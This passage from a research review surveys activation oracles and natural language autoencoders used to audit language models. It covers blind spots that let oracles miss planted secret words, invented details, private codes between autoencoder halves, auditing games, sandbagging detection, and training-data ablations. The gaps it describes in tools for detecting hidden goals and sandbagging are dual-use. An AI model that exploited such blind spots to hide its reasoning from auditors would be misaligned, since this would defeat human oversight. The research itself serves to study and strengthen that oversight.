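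They also fine-tuned a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle mostly missed "leaf" and found "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Both words were in the same activations, so the difference must have come from the oracles. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from only layers 18 to 23 restored more of the missing word's probability than removing it from other layers, so the suppression seems to happen mainly in those middle layers.

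An auditor would have trouble noticing this, because the affected oracles often remained confident in a wrong word, and filtering by agreement might not help. The experiments cover only five words and one base model, so it isn't clear how common such blind spots are. But because they exist, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it isn't there, especially if the oracle was trained on the suspect model.

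### Reducing invented details

Separating reading from answering can make a reader's errors easier to find. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation, without showing it any question. A second model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. The first model learns to copy texts, then trains on pairs of its own reconstructions to prefer the one in each pair that preserves more of the meaning, names and numbers.

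One test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text absent from training. Readers trained to answer questions directly invented a patient's name 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for the two-step method. The two-step method rarely recovered the right name (3%, compared with 1% to 9% for the others), so it mostly avoided errors by leaving the name out. Without preference training, it invented names even less often (6%), so the improvement seems to come from reconstructing the text first rather than from preference training.

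The preference training improved recovery of the general meaning. On harmful requests, it raised the method's accuracy at identifying the user's intent from 64% to 77%, compared with 66% for the best of the other readers. But on the patient summaries, accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as the answering model scored with no information. The method is also designed for text inversion, so it makes a reader's account of the text more trustworthy but doesn't test whether the reader can report anything the text leaves out.

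Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce made-up claims in NLA descriptions. For the last 50 of 550 training rounds, they had Claude Opus 4.8 score the descriptions and reward accurate claims. This substantially increased the share of accurate claims about the text. An earlier attempt, which penalized false claims throughout training, had made the descriptions vague instead. For example, given an announcement about a Korean-language event, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two universities, while the NLA penalized throughout training described an academic event, probably at a university.

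The reward covers only claims that Claude can check against the text or its likely continuations. Claims about the model's private reasoning don't affect the reward, yet these are the claims an auditor would most like to trust.

### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

Without such a reward, the main check on an NLA's description is whether the second model can rebuild the activation from it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false one, using a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, but replacing a claim made the reconstruction detectably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims.

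The 2% is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The score seems to depend mainly on the gist. It changed little when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but fell sharply when the important words were hidden. The specific facts were also hard to find in the activations with a probe, so the NLA was probably filling in details that weren't there.

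Dingeto found another problem in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact is known. In all five ordinary training runs, the two halves of the NLA developed private codes, which are false statements that still help the second half rebuild the activation. For example, the first half might write "mirror" whenever the object is a lamp, and the second half could learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". Dingeto tested for these codes with a second reconstructor that had never trained with the first half. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The public NLA's score held up under paraphrasing, so there is less reason to suspect such codes there.

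*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a more general objection, without new experiments, that a description can identify an activation without explaining it correctly. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation, so the second part, which explains what the activation does, could be false without affecting the reconstruction.

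They propose reporting the two parts separately and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model. One test is to edit the description, rebuild the activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, the model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time.

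This works less well for claims about beliefs or hidden goals. If editing the claim "the model thinks it is being tested" changes the model's behaviour, the activation might represent that belief, or only that the prompt looks artificial. Šekrst and Geld argue that independent checks are weakest in the cases that make NLAs attractive for auditing.

### Competing with someone who has the transcript

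A reader can be useful even if everything it reports could be inferred from the text, as long as it reveals something people would otherwise miss. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with questions about a blogger's age group, a book's period, and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B each question in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations at a few positions in the text. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. So the NLA brought out information that Qwen's activations encoded but that Qwen couldn't readily report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor could ask Claude instead.

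In another of their tests, Qwen answers 30 multiple-choice questions where a black square marks the right option, then one where it marks a wrong option. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, a judge uses the NLA's description to decide whether the square was responsible, and the researchers check this by removing the square. Scores rose early in NLA training and then levelled off, and none of the new training methods clearly helped. For some other abilities, such as revealing how Qwen solved a mathematics problem, scores fell with longer training even as reconstruction improved.

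*Would this change your answer?* extends the same idea to behaviours that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described the range of a function called randomNum incorrectly in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, receives a transcript and a proposed edit like this one, and must predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It may consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

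None of the three tools made predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone, for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools' outputs changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

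This test is demanding because the predictor is a strong model that can already infer a lot from the transcript, and the activations may contain little about what the target would have done with a different prompt. But it also measures something close to what an auditor wants from an explanation. The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, where researchers plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning. Success in those games may therefore not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

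### What a convincing test needs

One control is to shuffle the activations between examples or leave them out. If the reader's score stays the same, it is relying on background knowledge, the wording of the question, or answers vague enough to fit any example. Jakkli and colleagues recommend a test without activations as a standard check. Neither version can rule out text inversion, because a reader that reconstructs the text from the activations also needs the right ones.

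Testing whether the reader is reading activations or guessing from the text requires a text-only baseline. The baseline should have the full transcript and be at least as capable as the reader, since a weak baseline makes any reader look good. In a particularly close comparison, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the same tasks as the oracle, but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. The copy performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran the experiment only once and don't consider it strong evidence. Even if the result held up, an oracle could still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, or for auditing a different model.

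The last requirement is a set of facts that are absent from the text and that nobody could guess. The shuffled version of PersonaQA provides these and also works with the other controls. Researchers would first check that the target has learned that Maria Silva's favourite game is mancala. They would then ask the oracle about her in four conditions: with the target's activations on her name, with its activations on someone else's name, with her name as text and no activations, and with activations from a copy of the target that never trained on her biography. If the oracle answers "mancala" more often in the first condition than in the other three, and the same is true across many people, it must be getting the fact from the target.

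## Ablations: does broader training data widen generalization?

When a reader fails on an unfamiliar network or question, its developers often suggest more training data. Goel and colleagues blamed a small, uniform training set when their adapters couldn't describe a new kind of fine-tune, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest better training data as a promising way to make activation oracles more reliable. More data can mean more examples of the same kind, more kinds of question, or more kinds of network. The effects of these changes are hard to separate because adding a new kind of data usually makes the training set bigger too.

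Suppose a reader trained on 100,000 questions about sentiment improves when its training data also includes 100,000 questions about grammar. The improvement might come from the variety or just from the extra data. An *ablation*, an experiment that changes one ingredient of a method and keeps the rest, can separate the two by holding the total number of questions fixed. Here it would compare training on 200,000 sentiment questions with training on 100,000 of each kind. This is a demanding test of variety, because every grammar question replaces a sentiment question that might also have helped.

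*Interfaces and Modules* introduces a collection of 1,200 vision transformers with 100 architectures. Readers trained on the full range of architectures have a different test set from readers trained only on the smaller ones, so we can't tell from their scores what the larger architectures contributed.

### Mixing model zoos

*The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (Falk, Schürholt and Borth, 2025) most directly tests the effect of training on more kinds of network. It uses SANE, the encoder and decoder that split a network's weights into tokens, compress the tokens and reconstruct the weights. Earlier versions of SANE learned from one model zoo at a time, in which every network had the same architecture and image dataset.

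Mixing zoos causes a problem, because the typical size of the weights differs between layers and between datasets. An error that hardly matters among large weights can ruin a layer of small ones. Falk and colleagues therefore measure each error relative to the spread of the real weights in the same token:

normalized error = (rebuilt weight − real weight) / (standard deviation of the real weights in the token)

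An error of 0.01 counts as 1 in a token with a standard deviation of 0.01, but as 0.1 in a token with a standard deviation of 0.1. The loss squares these numbers, so the first error adds 100 times as much to it as the second. The calculation ignores the zeros that pad short tokens.

The main experiment used ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To test each encoder, the researchers gave it five networks trained on one dataset, sampled new vectors near their encodings, and decoded these into 200 networks. They kept the ten that did best on validation images and measured their accuracy without further training. Three of the five test datasets were absent from the encoder's training: Tiny-ImageNet, which resembles the CIFAR datasets, and house numbers and satellite images, which resemble them less. The table gives accuracy in percent.

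| Encoder trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | House numbers and satellite images (mean) | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 networks | 30.2 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 31 | 23.3 |
| 100 CIFAR-100 networks | 18.5 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 25 | 16.4 |
| 200 CIFAR-10 networks | 60.1 | 21.2 | 14.7 | 60 | 43.2 |
| 200 CIFAR-100 networks | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 53 | 43.0 |
| 200 networks from both zoos | 62.5 | 32.0 | 27.2 | 63 | 49.5 |

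In the paper's headline result, mixing zoos raises accuracy by an average of 29.65 percentage points. That figure compares training on 200 mixed networks with training on 100 from a single zoo, so it combines the effects of variety and size. Size mattered more than variety in this range. Doubling the number of networks from a single zoo adds 20 points for CIFAR-10 and 27 for CIFAR-100, while mixing adds only about 6 points when both encoders train on 200 networks.

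More diverse training data still helped. The mixed encoder beat each single-zoo encoder on that encoder's own dataset, even though it had trained on fewer networks from that dataset's zoo. On Tiny-ImageNet, it beat the better of the two single-zoo encoders by 2.4 points.

Longer training seems likely to explain part of the effect of size. Each encoder trained for 60 passes through its data, so doubling the number of networks also doubled the number of training steps, and the encoders trained on 100 networks may not have finished learning. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also point out that the networks in this ResNet-18 collection share their training settings and differ only in random seed. It would be surprising if an encoder learned that much about house numbers from 100 more seeds. The difference in training length doesn't affect the comparison at 200 networks.

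Falk and colleagues then varied both factors, training on 50 to 300 networks from one, two or three zoos. As they added networks, accuracy stopped improving sooner with a single zoo than with several. But when there were too few networks overall, mixing zoos made the results worse, apparently because the encoder got too few examples from the harder datasets. Variety therefore seems to help only once there are enough examples of each kind.

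In a similar experiment on classifiers with about 2,500 weights, the choice of zoo mattered more than the number of zoos. Mean accuracy over four datasets was 61.1% for an encoder trained on handwritten-digit networks and 72.9% for one trained on house-number networks. An encoder trained on both zoos, with twice as much data, reached only 73.3%.

These experiments tested writing weights, not answering questions about them, and each used a single architecture. The results on reading weights are mixed. The backdoor detector of Pitzalis and colleagues recognized a withheld attack better, on average, after training on several attacks than after training on one. But when Horwitz and colleagues added networks from three other families to a linear reader's training set, its accuracy on the original family fell, probably because the families don't share a basis. Training on more kinds of network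 may therefore help only if the reader can convert them to a common form.

*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) trains an encoder on the most varied collection, arbitrary models from the public repository Hugging Face, which have many architectures and little documentation. The encoder often outperforms ones trained on laboratory zoos and also works on networks for types of data absent from its training. These results are encouraging, but public models differ from zoo networks in many ways besides variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

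### Adding kinds of question

Karvonen and colleagues built up the training data for their activation oracles in steps. They began with 64,000 questions about system prompts, added yes-or-no classification questions to reach 400,000 examples, and then added context prediction to reach a million. The full mixture scored best in ten of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Since the full mixture is about 15 times as large as the initial set, these results don't show whether the improvement came from the variety of the data or its size.

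They therefore ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B. One oracle trained on 400,000 questions about system prompts and classification. Another trained on the same number of examples, but 60% were context prediction, which left only about 160,000 questions of the first two kinds. The second oracle did better on most measures. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so both variety and size helped.

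The oracle got better at answering questions after context prediction was added to its training, even though more than half of its question-and-answer data was removed. But context prediction also brought in new texts, from web pages and real conversations. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied texts from that of the new task, and it covers only one model.

The value of the broader mixture depended heavily on the model and the test. For Gemma-2-9B, an oracle trained only on system prompts was already about as good as the best earlier interpretability methods on the secret-word and gender games. For Qwen3-8B, such an oracle did poorly on the secret word and the facts about invented people, and the added data brought large gains. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the broader mixture did not improve results on the invented people, but its oracles also differed in other ways, such as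 reading only one layer and having a context-prediction task that covered only earlier tokens.

Training on a broader mixture also made results less sensitive to the learning rate. On the gender game, the Gemma oracle trained only on system prompts scored 91% at its best learning rate but 65% at its second best. The oracle trained on the full mixture was stable at all but the highest of the six rates tried.

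In preliminary experiments, Karvonen and colleagues also trained the oracle to answer about 180,000 yes-or-no questions about sparse autoencoder features and to predict which texts activate a feature most. The oracle became much better at describing these features and slightly better at some unfamiliar classification tasks. But it improved very little on the auditing games and sometimes got slightly worse, so they left out the two added tasks.

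### Improving the questions

Training data can also improve without growing or covering more kinds of task. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained every version of their Qwen3-8B oracle on 50 million tokens and changed one part of the recipe at a time. They scored the oracles on AObench, where guessing scores 0.

They suspected that the LatentQA questions about system prompts were teaching oracles to be vague, because many of the answers may be hard to recover from the activations, which rewards guessing. To get better questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target's reasoning in two. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but could plausibly be answered from the target's activations on it. For instance, if the target is about to abandon one method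 of solving a problem, the question might be which method it will try next.

Replacing only the LatentQA questions with these raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310. This was the largest gain from any single step, and it came without adding tasks or tokens. Some of the gain may have come from training that more closely matched the tests, because several AObench tests also concern the target's reasoning. A disproportionate share of the reasoning in the new texts was about mathematics, so the texts were not especially varied.

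Using the target's own writing instead of web pages for context prediction had a smaller effect, alone raising the score from 0.244 to 0.274. All the changes together raised it to 0.435, but two of them didn't involve the choice of questions or texts. The oracle received activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and the researchers doubled the strength at which they inserted them. The new questions alone account for about a third of the total gain. Bauer and colleagues call the improvement in capability marginal and emphasize more that the oracle's answers became more specific and contained fewer inventions.

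Oracles trained on narrow tasks, such as predicting particular facts about a model's reasoning, consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. More training on context prediction did not always help, because an oracle can keep getting better at predicting text without giving better answers. Most of the improvement on AObench came in the first tenth of training.

### More examples, and forgetting

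*Universal Activation Verbalizer* provides the cleanest evidence on how the number of training examples affects performance. In it, a decoder answers questions about activations that an adapter has translated. The researchers trained it on 200,000, 422,000, 750,000 or 951,000 question-answer pairs, each time after the same first stage of training. Its answers generally improved with more data, and the full set gave the best results overall.

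The curve is evidence about the size of the training set, not its diversity, although the paper credits "larger and more diverse" supervision. The smaller sets are samples of the full one, so all four should contain roughly the same mix of question types. The 951,000 questions also concern only about 245,000 texts, none longer than 64 tokens, so the full set is less extensive than the question count suggests.

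In another experiment, the researchers changed the kinds of question. They first trained a reader to classify and summarize texts, then tried two ways of teaching it to retrieve facts, such as a person's profession. The table gives the BERTScore for each.

| Training | Classification and summaries | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and summaries | 0.314 | 0.143 |
| Classification and summaries, then facts alone | 0.195 | 0.366 |
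| All three together | 0.314 | 0.361 |

The first reader did badly on questions about facts, so training on the other two kinds of question did little for this third kind. Some of the gap may come from style, since a reader that has learned to write whole sentences will score poorly when the reference answer is a name or a date. Further training on facts alone fixed the poor performance on facts but made the reader much worse at its original tasks. Training on everything together gave nearly the same score on facts without hurting the original tasks.

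Bauer and colleagues saw the same kind of forgetting when they trained an oracle on one task after another. They recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks. Anyone adding a new kind of question to an existing reader therefore needs to keep some of its old training data.

### Many questions, few language models

Developers of activation readers have mostly broadened the training questions. For example, the oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer of Qwen3.6-27B. Of its training data, 37.5% consists of questions about what the model assumes about its user, 37.5% of context prediction, 20% of predicting the model's replies, and 5% of predicting the next step of its reasoning. These tasks are quite different, but they all use the same target model.

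Studies usually don't vary the number of target models a reader is trained on. Even *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which reuses a decoder across model families, never compares a reader trained on two targets with one trained on five. Bersia and Gaintseva varied which fine-tuned model supplied the activations, but not the number of models. Bauer and colleagues list training on activations from fine-tuned models as a direction for future work.

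The adapters that make fine-tuned models describe themselves are trained on many networks. Shenoy and colleagues found that theirs generalized better with more varied training data, but each category of behaviour adds both new fine-tunes and a new type of answer, so the effect of new networks can't be separated from the effect of new questions. The best overall results came from training on six of the eight categories rather than all eight, although adding examples of sandbagging improved the detection of models that sandbag. Every fine-tune in their main experiments started from the same Llama model, so this variety doesn't extend to unrelated models.

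A few systems, including the shared activation space of Kim and colleagues and the hypernetwork of Devine and colleagues, have shared components trained on four or five separate language models. But no published experiment seems to have varied the number of independently trained language models while holding the amount of data fixed. It is therefore unknown whether an activation reader trained on ten language models would adapt to an eleventh more easily than a reader trained on the same number of examples from one model.
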